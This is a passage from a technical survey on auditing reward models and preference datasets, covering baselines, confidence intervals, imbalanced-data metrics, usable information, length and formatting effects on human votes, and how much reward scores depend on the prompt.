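A carelessly trained baseline makes the full-input model look better. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) tried ten learning rates for each reward model, saved a copy every 20 training steps and kept the copy with the best validation accuracy. A baseline compared with such a model should get a similar search. The headline study tried ten regularisation strengths for its TF-IDF baseline, using five-fold cross-validation on the training pairs, and the baseline reached 69.4% on the test pairs. Proebsting and Poliak kept the default settings because they only wanted to know whether artifacts existed. Default settings are enough for that when the baseline succeeds, but they would be a poor basis for declaring a dataset clean or for saying how far a full-input model exceeds what the partial input allows.

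Even among one-line rules, finding the strongest baseline takes a proper search. Naagarajan and Streif's standard rules for agent failures always name the first, middle or last step. On one part of Who&When, another benchmark of agent failures, the best of these rules scored 14.2%, but always naming the second step scored 26.0%. The best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark was 25.4%, which looks like skill compared with the best standard rule but is slightly below the second-step rule. Three later systems scored 38.1% to 51.6%, above both rules.

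Searching for the best rule on the test set would give the baseline an unfair advantage, so Naagarajan and Streif chose the rule on a random half of the runs, scored it on the other half and averaged the results over 2,000 random splits. For the three standard rules, this changed the baseline's score by about one point on average and by 4.6 points at most.

Confidence intervals also have to account for related examples. The usual formula assumes that all examples are independent, but responses to the same prompt are not. If each prompt has *m* examples and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the accuracy grows by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With seven responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 4, so the interval is twice as wide.

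Resampling by prompt deals with this without an estimate of ρ. The auditor randomly draws as many prompts as the original test set contains, with replacement, takes every example that belongs to each drawn prompt, and recomputes the score. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Scoring the baseline and the full-input model on the same draws also gives an interval for the difference between their scores, which is usually narrower than two separate intervals would suggest. *BanglaShield* (2026), a study of safety classifiers for Bangla prompts in several written forms, uses 1,000 paired resamples of item identifiers.

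### Scores when harm is rare

On Mishra and colleagues' test set, where 3.56% of the examples are harmful, always answering "safe" is 96.4% accurate. Their best classifier, a fine-tuned Llama Guard, caught 87.6% of the harmful responses, and 74.9% of the responses it flagged were harmful. Those figures imply an accuracy of about 98.5%, only two points higher than a rule that catches nothing. A prompt-only baseline's accuracy would have to fall within that two-point range.

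Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of harmful examples that set off an alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, and AUPRC summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. Llama Guard's AUPRC was 0.885, compared with about 0.036 for a random scorer, whose alarms are correct 3.56% of the time at any threshold.

The chance level of AUPRC changes with the share of harmful examples, so AUPRC values from datasets with different harm rates are not comparable. A random scorer would get 0.5 on a balanced test set. Mishra and colleagues tried raising the harmful share to 20% by resampling, but only in training.

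The area under the ROC curve does not depend on how common harm is. This makes it convenient for comparing datasets, but it can mislead readers about how many alarms are correct. One of Naagarajan and Streif's detectors caught 63% of failed runs and raised a false alarm on 10% of successful ones. If 5% of runs fail, a quarter of its alarms are correct, but if 1% fail, only 6% of its alarms are correct.

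F1 combines precision and recall at one threshold, and its chance level depends on how chance is defined. On Mishra and colleagues' test set, always answering "safe" gives an F1 of 0 and always answering "harmful" gives 0.07, so the report should state which rule it counts as chance. A baseline's scores may also cover a different range from the full-input model's, so a threshold chosen for the full-input model can make a useful baseline look useless. Mishra and colleagues used validation data to choose a separate threshold for each kind of input.

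### A length baseline on 2,000 pairs

Suppose a test set has 2,000 preference pairs, each from a different prompt and with no ties in length. Annotators chose the longer response in 1,160 of them, so the rule "pick the longer response" is 58% accurate. The standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 2,000), or 1.1 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 55.8% to 60.2%, well above the 50% expected by chance. If the pairs instead came from 500 prompts with four pairs each, and the correlation within prompts were 0.3, the interval would widen to about 55.0% to 61.0%.

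A full-input reward model scores 72% on the same pairs, 22 points above chance. The length rule scores 8 points above chance, so its gain is 8/22, or 36%, of the model's. This ratio is a useful summary of the dataset, but readers can easily mistake it for the share of the model's decisions that length caused. The table shows two hypothetical models that both score 72%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
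| Correct where annotators chose the longer response (1,160 pairs) | 835 | 1,102 |
| Correct where annotators chose the shorter response (840 pairs) | 605 | 338 |
| Correct in total | 1,440 (72%) | 1,440 (72%) |
| Pairs where the model picks the longer response | 1,070 (53.5%) | 1,604 (80.2%) |

The ratio is 36% for both models, even though Model A is equally accurate whichever response is longer, as a model that ignored length could be, while Model B picks the longer response four times in five. The ratio misses this difference because it is calculated from two accuracies, neither of which depends on which pairs the model got right. Residual accuracy, the accuracy on the 840 pairs that the length rule gets wrong, does distinguish the models. It is 72% for Model A and 40% for Model B. Model B might still be responding to thoroughness rather than to length itself.

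The ratio is also unstable when the full-input model is weak. If the model scored 54% and the length rule 52%, the ratio would be 50%, but a one-point change in either accuracy would shift it a lot. Naagarajan and Streif had a similar problem with a score that divides a method's gain over the best positional rule by the largest possible gain over that rule. Where the rule was already 96% accurate, one method scored −23.3. They put the plain difference in accuracy first, and an audit should do the same.

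### Measuring a cue in bits

Accuracy records only whether the preferred label got the higher probability, so 51% and 99% confidence count the same. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, measure instead how much an input reduces a model's uncertainty about the label. They build on earlier work by Xu and colleagues. *V* stands for a family of models, such as everything that fine-tuning BERT could produce. Write *f*[*x*](*y*) for the probability that model *f* gives to label *y* after seeing input *x*, and ∅ for an empty input. Then

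H_V(*Y*) = the lowest average of −log₂ *f*[∅](*y*) that any model in *V* can reach,

H_V(*Y* | *X*) = the lowest average of −log₂ *f*[*x*](*y*) that any model in *V* can reach,

I_V(*X* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y* | *X*).

The last quantity is V-usable information. To estimate it, the auditor trains one model on the slice and another on empty inputs, then compares their average log loss on held-out examples.

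The order of the responses in the 2,000 pairs is randomised, so a model with an empty input does best by giving each response a probability of 0.5, for a log loss of 1 bit per pair. The longer response was preferred in 58% of pairs, so a model told only which response is longer does best by giving that response a probability of 0.58. Its loss is −log₂ 0.58 = 0.786 bits when the longer response was preferred and −log₂ 0.42 = 1.252 bits when it was not. The average loss is 0.58 × 0.786 + 0.42 × 1.252 = 0.981 bits, so the length comparison provides about 0.019 bits of usable information per pair.

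If the full-input model gave its pick a probability of 0.72 every time, the same calculation would yield 0.145 bits. Length would then account for 13% of the full-input model's information but 36% of the gain in accuracy. Both figures are correct, and the difference between them is another reason not to read either as the share of decisions that length explains.

The measure is zero whenever the slice and the label are independent, however unbalanced the labels are, so an auditor need not work out a new chance level for each dataset. It also makes the choice of predictor explicit, because an estimate in bits means little unless the auditor names the family of models. Encrypting a text removes no information in the ordinary sense, but makes the information unusable to a model that cannot decrypt it. Similarly, if the labels favor medium-length responses, length contains usable information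 for a regression on length bands but none for the rule that picks the longer response.

Log loss penalizes overconfidence heavily, since giving the correct label a probability of 0.01 adds 6.6 bits to the loss for that example. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models on SNLI for ten epochs, the estimated information was lowest at the end, while accuracy was only slightly below its peak. Auditors should use held-out log loss to decide when to stop training.

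On SNLI, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that BERT could extract 1.06 to 1.31 bits of information from the complete input, depending on the label, and 0.55 to 0.59 bits from the hypothesis alone. The premise alone gave almost zero, as expected, because workers wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise. In a dataset of posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, the full text contained 0.724 bits, and 50 potentially offensive words contained 0.490. Many of those words were slurs, so part of that information is legitimate evidence for the label.

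They also measured how much a slice adds to information the model already has. For an input *X* and known information *B*, this is H_V(*Y* | *B*) − H_V(*Y* | *B* and *X*). When BERT already had a sentiment label for each post, the 50 words still added 0.482 bits, so they carried information beyond negative tone. With *B* as the response and *X* as the prompt, the same formula would estimate how much the prompt helps a model predict the labels in a preference dataset once it has the response.

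## How far length and formatting predict human preferences

The rule "pick the longer response" matches the label between 53% and 72% of the time on eight preference datasets where researchers have tried it. Singhal, Xu and colleagues tested three of them in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). WebGPT has 19,600 pairs of long answers to questions, labeled by human annotators. Stack has 100,000 pairs from the StackExchange question-and-answer sites, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD has 40,000 pairs and no annotators. A language model wrote both responses, one of them with an added instruction, such as "generate unhelpful outputs", that made it worse.

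Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on each dataset. They had a language model write eight responses to each prompt and measured how strongly the reward model's scores correlated with response length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response wins | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

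On each dataset, the length rule improves on chance by 44% to 50% as much as the reward model does. To see what the labels contained besides length, Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer responses won and lost equally often at each length difference. A reward model trained on the balanced WebGPT data was 52.6% accurate, which is close to chance, though it also had fewer pairs to learn from. One trained on the balanced Stack data was 61.9% accurate, so those labels contain learnable information besides length.

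They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

*R*(*y*) = 1 − | length(*y*) / *L* − 1 |

Singhal and colleagues used a reward formula that gives the highest reward when a response has exactly *L* tokens, with *L* well above the language model's usual length. After reinforcement learning with this formula, the language model beat the version from before that training in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Training with the learned reward models instead gave 58%, 58% and 63%. Language models judged the comparisons in place of human annotators, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these judges may favour length too.

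Length does not explain all of that improvement. On WebGPT, the longest of eight responses from the original model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. The model trained on the formula won 56% with shorter responses, which averaged 118 tokens.

### Newer datasets and voting arenas

In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained an assistant from the same base model, and people at a conference and online voted between pairs of anonymous answers. The longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Some of this reflects which assistant wrote the answer. The lowest-rated assistant's median answer was 473 characters long, and 21% of its answers had fewer than 150 characters.

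In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to compare answers to legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers and was told to make each one excellent, good or intermediate. The answer meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of pairs. The lawyers preferred it 66.9% of the time, so always choosing the longer answer would predict their preference about 67% of the time. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 study in which a language model applied a length-preferring rule to Chatbot Arena and PRISM, two other datasets of human choices.

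| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Longer response wins |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | People talking to an assistant | 52.9% |
| WebGPT | Human annotators | 55.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a website | 57.1% |
| PRISM | Participants from many countries | 57.7% |
| Stack | Upvotes | 59.6% |
| RLCD | Instructions to a language model | 63.1% |
| JudgmentBench | Lawyers | about 67% |
| RSI Arena | Conference attendees and online visitors | 72% |

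The percentage of comparisons in which people prefer the longer response depends on how much the two responses differ, and it can also depend on the question, so a higher percentage does not mean that those people like length more. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for AI judges, people preferred longer responses most often in Hindi, reaching 85.6% when they judged relevance. The same benchmark suggests that labels from AI judges may contain a stronger length cue than human labels. When annotators called a comparison a tie and an AI judge did not, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time.

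### A small effect in HH-RLHF and a larger one among clinicians

Oprea and Bâra found that chosen responses in HH-RLHF were on average only 16 characters, or about three words, longer than rejected ones. Preference had a correlation of 0.017 with sentiment and −0.007 with the number of politeness markers. Their refusal indicator flagged 72% to 73% of both chosen and rejected responses. That seems too high, so the indicator probably picks up other text too, which would hide any real difference in refusals.

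Comparing all chosen responses with all rejected ones can also miss a cue. Suppose every chosen response in a dataset were 16 characters longer than its rejected partner. The two length distributions would look nearly identical, because lengths vary so much between prompts, but the length rule would always be right. The 52.9% figure rules this out for length in HH-RLHF, but ruling it out for politeness and sentiment requires comparing the responses within each pair.

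In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) studied 26,804 choices that more than 700 clinicians made between answers from 13 language models. Winning answers were systematically longer. The clinicians also rated answers for harmlessness from −2 to +2, where a negative score meant a clinically meaningful failure. Long answers failed in 50% of ratings and short answers in 23%. However, answers to long case descriptions also failed more often than answers to short case descriptions (37% against 22%), so harder cases may have led to longer answers.

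Comparisons within pairs are more reassuring about the clinicians' judgement. Elhassan and colleagues had harmlessness ratings of both answers for about 5,160 choices. The preferred answer scored higher in 54% of these, the same in 42% and lower in 4%, so clinicians nearly always preferred the safer answer when the two differed in harmlessness. But something other than harmlessness decided the vote in the ties, and those votes still count in a ranking of models. The most preferred model failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings and the second most preferred in 7.2%, though the models did not all answer the same cases.

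Elhassan and colleagues then tested how well groups of features explained the votes, using a pseudo-R² that is 0 for a model no better than chance. Accuracy and harmlessness ratings scored 0.551, while a "surface" group scored 0.588. The surface group also contains the clinicians' own ratings of clarity and completeness, which many people would call quality, so its score does not reflect length alone. All the features together scored 0.731, so the surface group added only 0.18 to what the accuracy and harmlessness ratings explained. Refusals and advice to seek further care explained almost nothing (0.0002), which agrees with the HH-RLHF result.

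The two studies differ most in how the pairs were made. Most pairs in HH-RLHF contain responses of similar length, so length has little chance to matter. The clinicians compared 13 models with different writing habits, and a popular model that writes long answers will make length look influential. The same can happen with formatting. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes from an arena run by the French government. One standard deviation more bold text was associated with 29.1% higher odds of winning, but only 11.0% higher odds after accounting for which model wrote each answer.

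The annotators' tasks may matter too. Missing information can be dangerous in a clinical answer, so clinicians have a reason to value completeness. HH-RLHF mixes ordinary requests for help with attempts to provoke harmful replies. If annotators prefer longer replies when answering ordinary requests and shorter replies when answering provocations, the two effects will partly cancel.

### Formatting, vocabulary and tone

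Most formatting features are simple counts. Zilinskas and colleagues searched each answer for the markdown symbols that produce headers, list items, bold text and code blocks, and counted emoji. They added the difference between the two answers on each feature to a Bradley-Terry model with a term for each language model. The table shows the change in the odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation.

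| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language features too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| List items | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

The last column uses about 10,000 fewer votes because some measurements were missing. An 11% increase in the odds would raise the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 52.6%.

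Longer answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, so the estimated effect of one feature tested alone includes some of the effects of the others. Testing them together corrects this, but the overlap can make the individual estimates unstable. Huang and colleagues ran two rounds of voting less than two weeks apart. In the first, lists (0.29) and bold text (0.22) had larger coefficients than length (0.17). In the second, length had the largest coefficient (0.39) and bold text had none. The assistants had changed between rounds, and each estimate rests on only about a thousand votes. An auditor can be more confident in the accuracy of a baseline that uses all the features than in any one coefficient.

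Measures of lexical diversity can mislead when they depend on length. The type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, tends to fall as an answer gets longer. If an answer has 70 different words in its first 100 and adds 30 new ones in its next 100, its ratio falls from 0.7 to 0.5. In the French votes, a higher ratio was associated with 26.3% lower odds of winning, which could be misread as a dislike of varied vocabulary. Zilinskas and colleagues also averaged the ratio over a moving window of 50 tokens, which nearly removes the dependence on length. A higher value on this measure was associated with 16.8% higher odds, the largest positive effect in the joint model and about twice that of length (8.3%). The researchers caution that this measure may reflect technical or topic-specific words rather than richer writing.

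The effects of length and formatting can differ between groups of answers, and a baseline with a single weight per feature would miss much of this variation. Among shorter answers, one standard deviation more length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. Code blocks helped in coding tasks (+13.1%) and hurt in writing tasks (−6.1%), which probably explains why their overall effect was close to zero.

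Measuring tone requires a classifier or a word list rather than a count of symbols. Oprea and Bâra scored toxicity with an existing software library and found that more toxic responses were somewhat less likely to be preferred. Adding toxicity and their three other features to a reward model raised its accuracy from 72% to 83%. They attribute this gain to interactions between features that are weak individually. The gain is surprisingly large, since they computed all four features from text that the reward model already received as input, and it needs replication.

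Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked at 2,500 pairs of responses from the Skywork collection, which developers have used to train many reward models. When only one response contained a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

### Whether preferring length is a bias

People may prefer longer answers for their length or for the information that comes with it. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French arena's data, acknowledges that some users may not read both answers carefully and that the influence of style is hard to separate from genuine preference.

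Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length matters mainly because longer answers contain more information. They propose that the quality of an answer *z* to an instruction *x* has two parts:

*Q*(*z* | *x*) ∝ *D*(*z* | *x*) + *H*(*z* | *x*)

*D* is desirability, which covers length-independent properties such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. *H* is information mass, measured as the conditional entropy of the answer given the instruction. Roughly, this is how much of the answer a reader could not have predicted from the instruction.

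They tested each part by changing GPT-4's answers. Repeating an answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and the repeated version lost to the original more often than it won. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. Asking for more detail, with no other restriction on the answer, raised both information mass and the win rate, while asking for brevity lowered both.

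These results show that extra words alone are not enough to win, but they leave much of the dispute open. The judge was GPT-4, so the experiment is weak evidence about human preferences. A triple repetition is also so odd that it could lose even if the judge favored longer answers, whereas ordinary padding is harder to notice. Entropy is also a flawed measure of useful information, because a surprising false statement can raise it as much as a surprising true one.

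Yang, Chen and colleagues tested people directly by reversing which answer was longer. They kept each "excellent" legal answer and had the model rewrite the weaker one to reverse the gap in word count. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the new version had about 1,300. Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 such pairs. They had preferred the excellent answer 70.3% of the time before the change, but only 43.7% of the time afterwards.

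A simple model splits the original 20.3-point advantage over chance into a length part *L* and a remainder *Q*:

before: 50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3
after: 50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7

This gives *L* = 13.3 points and *Q* = 7.0 points, so about two thirds of the advantage was associated with length. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 5.7 to 20.5 points for *L*. Yang, Chen and colleagues point out that they also do not show that the lawyers were biased, because a rewritten answer with nearly twice as many words may contain more useful analysis.

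Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to keep the content fixed while a language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one of five features, including length, lists and jargon. Three people judged each pair. Across the five features, the average correlation was slightly negative with human preferences (−0.12) but positive with a reward model's (+0.36). That suggests people do not reward these features for their own sake. But the rewriting sometimes changed the content. In the published example of a longer answer, the new version adds a recommendation of at least 30 minutes of daily exercise and a mention of cortisol.

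The French arena offers indirect evidence about whether style only distorts votes. If it did, correcting for style should bring the ranking of models closer to their measured abilities. Across 38 models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure based on benchmarks. The correlation fell to 0.703 after correcting for formatting, a change well within the margin of error, and to 0.635 after also correcting for length and language. These figures do not support the idea that style is pure bias, but the benchmarks may not measure what voters wanted.

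### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

An experiment to separate the two explanations would need to vary length and information independently, with people as judges. Researchers could start with one answer and write three variants: a padded one that makes the same points in more words, a denser one that makes more points in the same number of words, and a short one that makes more points in fewer words. If people prefer length itself, they should choose the padded variant, whereas a preference for information would favor the other two.

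| Comparison | If people reward length | If people reward information |
|---|---|---|
| Padded against original | Padded wins | Tie, or original wins |
| Denser against original | Tie | Denser wins |
| Padded against short with more points | Padded wins | Short wins |

The last comparison is the most informative because the two explanations predict opposite results. If both are partly true, the win rates would show their relative strength. A separate group of readers would have to list the points in each version and check that they are correct and relevant, since published attempts at padding show how easily it introduces new claims.

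The clinical data could provide an easier test. Elhassan and colleagues combined length with clarity and completeness, but they could instead fit length alone and then add the completeness ratings. If length then stopped predicting the votes, that would support the information explanation. The completeness ratings would need to come from clinicians who had not voted on the same pair, because someone who already prefers an answer may also rate it as more complete.

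## Scoring a response without its prompt, or from its opening alone

Length and formatting are a small part of the information in a response. A person who reads the whole response without the prompt can also notice rudeness, poor grammar or a false statement, and can often guess the prompt. A reward model can use all of this too, and its training does little to make it use the prompt.

### Why the loss can fall without the prompt

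The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the score gap within each pair, so a model could lower it without the prompt by memorising which responses annotators chose. Memorisation doesn't help with new pairs, but learning general features of good responses does, and a model can learn many of those without the prompt too.

The loss would penalise a prompt-blind model if the same two responses appeared under two prompts with opposite labels. If *d* is the score difference the model gives the pair, its average loss over the two prompts is

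½ [ log(1 + e^(−*d*)) + log(1 + e^*d*) ],

which is lowest at *d* = 0, where it equals 0.69, the same as for guessing. But possible responses vastly outnumber the examples in any dataset, as Mao and colleagues point out, so the same pair seldom occurs twice.

QRM-Llama3-8B was the reward model whose score gaps stayed near their original values in the prompt-replacement test. Both datasets in the test came from its training data, so it had already seen each pair with its correct prompt.

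An unchanged gap isn't always a mistake, because a rude, ungrammatical reply is worse than a polite, clear one under almost any prompt. In the egg example, changing the question from boiling times to nutrition should reverse the preference, but a random prompt rarely does that. If the new prompt is a request for a poem about autumn, both responses fail, and it is unclear what the gap should be.

### Splitting a reward gap into two parts

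Mao and colleagues propose a way to measure how much of a gap depends on the prompt. Write Δ*r*(*x*) for the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's under prompt *x*. They split it into a prompt-free part *F*, which is the same for every prompt, and a prompt-related part, which is whatever remains:

Δ*r*(*x*) = *F* + ( Δ*r*(*x*) − *F* ).

They choose *F* so that

average over prompts of σ( Δ*r*(*x*) − *F* ) = ½.

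The average covers the prompts that could have led to these two responses. Once *F* is removed, the remaining gap favours neither response on average, so any preference that remains must come from the particular prompt. Mao and colleagues derive this condition from information theory. They require the prompt-related preference to carry no information about the model's overall preference between the responses, and otherwise to be as informative as possible.

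The average falls steadily as *F* rises, so a binary search can find the right value. Suppose a reward model's scores always lie between −4 and 4, so gaps lie between −8 and 8. One pair has a gap of 3 under its own prompt and gaps of 2 and 1 under two other prompts, all equally weighted. The search starts in the middle of the range and halves it at each step.

| Trial value of *F* | σ(3 − *F*) | σ(2 − *F*) | σ(1 − *F*) | Average | Next step |
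|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.85 | Try a higher value |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.15 | Try a lower value |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.50 | Stop |

The prompt-free part is 2, so two thirds of the gap under the pair's own prompt would be there whatever the user had asked.

Averaging the three gaps would also give 2, but an average is sensitive to extreme values. If the gap under the pair's own prompt were 8 instead of 3, the average would rise to 3.7, while *F* would rise only to 2.65. Mao and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which one response scores a point lower than the other on 99.9% of prompts but has a far higher average because it scores a million points higher on the remaining 0.1%.

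The weights are harder to justify. Researchers with access to the language model that wrote the responses can calculate how likely it was to write them for each prompt. Otherwise, Mao and colleagues give the pair's own prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among randomly drawn prompts. In the example, giving the pair's own prompt half the weight raises *F* from 2 to about 2.3, and giving it all the weight raises *F* to 3, which makes the whole gap prompt-free. An auditor who reports a prompt-free share should therefore report the weights too.

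### Training on pairs with small prompt-free gaps

Mao and colleagues also use the split to choose training examples. If a pair has a large prompt-free gap, the model already scores the chosen response higher regardless of the prompt, and more training on that pair may strengthen this bias. If the gap is negative, training on the pair can correct a bias toward the rejected response. At each step, their method trains on pairs whose prompt-free gap is below a moving threshold and defers the others, up to a limited number of times.

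They tested the method on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs about chat, safety and reasoning. Two of the training sets were altered versions of SHP, which contains replies written by people on Reddit. In one, the chosen response was longer in 80% of pairs. The other included added copies of pairs with the labels reversed and an instruction in the prompt to justify the reversal, such as a request for the shortest possible response.

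| Training data | Starting model | Ordinary training | Small prompt-free gaps first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, mostly longer responses chosen | Llama 3.2 1B | 50.6% | 55.8% |
| SHP with reversed copies | Llama 3.2 1B | 46.4% | 51.6% |
| 300,000 pairs from a public mixture | Llama 3 8B | 72% | 82% |
| 300,000 pairs from a public mixture | Mistral 7B | 66% | 75% |

Training on the SHP pairs without any reversed copies gave 52.0%, so the method avoided nearly all the damage the copies caused, mainly by prioritizing the original pairs. RRM, an earlier method that adds artificial prompt-response combinations to the data, reached 77% and 70% on the public mixture, about half the improvement.

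These gains suggest that reward models generalise better when they rely less on preferences that don't depend on the prompt. However, the method also favours pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly, and extra training on those pairs could explain part of the gain. Mao and colleagues don't use the prompt-related part on its own as a score, because a real reward model may not simply add the two parts.

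### Reward models trained on the openings of responses

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) kept the prompts but truncated the responses. Starting from a two-billion-parameter version of Gemma, they trained reward models on the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of the tokens in each response and tested them on RewardBench.

| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
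|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

Deleting the second half of every response lowered the score by at most 0.6 points, and it raised the score on RLHFlow by 6.2 points. Keeping only a quarter of each response lowered the score by between 3 and 10 points.

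Accuracy changed more in some categories than the totals show. With only the first 40% of each Skywork response, accuracy on chat fell from 81% to 70%, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70% to 81%. The improvement on RLHFlow comes almost entirely from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 60% to 84% with half the text removed. Variation between training runs may explain part of a change that large, so repeating each run several times would be worthwhile.

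RewardBench contains complete responses, so these models are not strictly partial-input baselines. Qi and colleagues came closer by training and testing separate models on truncated UltraFeedback responses for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. Average accuracy was 88% with either the full response or its first half, 80% with the first fifth and 71% with the first tenth.

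Cutting responses by percentage leaves a length cue in the data. If one response has 1,000 tokens and the other has 500, their first tenths have 100 and 50, so one excerpt is still twice as long as the other. Some of that 71% may therefore come from length. Keeping the same number of tokens from every response, say the first 50, would remove most of this cue.

### Artifact, or simply where quality shows

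Qi and colleagues illustrate their finding with the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Both responses state an answer in the first sentence and then defend it. The label is correct, and anyone who knows the right answer can choose between the responses after one sentence, so the early signal is valid here. It would be an artifact if the opening only identified the language model that wrote most of the chosen responses, or contained a stock phrase that happened to be common among them.

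The pattern might also arise because language models write one token at a time and tend to continue as they began, so the rest of a response adds little. Qi and colleagues tested this on SHP, whose replies were written by people on Reddit. The pattern persisted, and they conclude that it probably comes from the structure of responses in general. Machine writing is therefore unlikely to be the only cause, but artifacts could still contribute, since Reddit users may vote after reading a few sentences and the truncated replies still differ in length.

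It would be useful to compare the reward model with annotators who see only the prompt and the first 40% of each response. If the annotators agree with the original labels as often as the reward model does, the opening probably contains ordinary evidence of quality.

Reward models also need testing on pairs that share an opening and differ only near the end, such as two proofs, one with a mistake in its last step. A model trained on openings could fail on these pairs and still do well on a benchmark where the opening is usually enough to tell which response is better. Qi and colleagues warn that training on truncated data may improve scores while moving models further from human values.

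### Scores under the wrong prompt

The evidence so far suggesting that prompts are unimportant is limited, because Mao and colleagues measured only the gap between two scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how far a single response's score falls when it is paired with the wrong prompt, using responses from HelpSteer2 and six reward models with seven to eight billion parameters.

Replacing each prompt with a random one from the same dataset lowered scores by 3.2 to 3.7 standard deviations for five of the six models and by 1.1 for the other, Tulu 3. Responses scored higher with their own prompt than with any of four random ones 88% to 99% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. Prompts on related tasks lowered scores less, by 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations. Differences between three paraphrases of the correct prompt accounted for only 1% to 5% of the variance in scores.

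A control experiment replaced every response with a polite sentence that thanked the user and promised to help. The original prompt then scored higher than all four random prompts about 20% of the time, the rate expected when the reply is unrelated to any of them. When the alternatives were related tasks, two models gave the original prompt the highest score 43% and 47% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. For those two models, part of the score difference between the original and related prompts therefore comes from the prompts themselves, not from how well the response matches them.

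These results are compatible with the unchanged gaps that Mao and colleagues found. Suppose two responses score 5 and 3 under the correct prompt and 1 and −1 under a random one. Both scores fall by 4, so they clearly depend on the prompt, but the gap between them is 2 under either prompt. A reward model can detect that a response is off topic and still compare two responses mostly by their general qualities.

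When every prompt was replaced with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond.", responses that had originally answered the same prompt still received similar scores. Between 44% and 59% of the variance in scores lay between the original prompts, compared with 34% to 64% when the models were given the real prompts. The responses alone evidently contain enough information about the task to set the general level of the scores. But on HelpSteer, where human ratings also differ between prompts, the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating nearly disappeared, falling from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15.

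Small formatting errors can distort tests like these. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed the marker that ends the text, the drop under random prompts shrank by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations for four models. An auditor who left the marker out by accident could wrongly conclude that those models barely used the prompt.

### Choosing responses from many prompts

Developers also use reward models to choose training data from a pool of responses to many prompts. Here, unlike in a pairwise comparison, a prompt's overall score level affects which responses they choose.

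To find out whether these prompt-level differences are useful, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the top-scoring 30% of responses from HelpSteer's validation set, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The selected responses had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the reward model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then adjusted each score by subtracting the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt. This didn't change any rankings within a prompt, but the average rating of the top 30% fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 as judges, it fell by 0.10 and 0.22 points.

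The reward models' scores therefore contained useful information about which prompts had good responses, even though pairwise training does not require them to. Training can add more of this information, since small reward models that learned each prompt's average rating as well as the differences within prompts selected responses rated about 0.1 points higher than models trained only on the differences. The practical benefit is uncertain, because a preliminary experiment found no difference between language models trained on data selected with and without the subtraction.

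### Prompts that change the right answer

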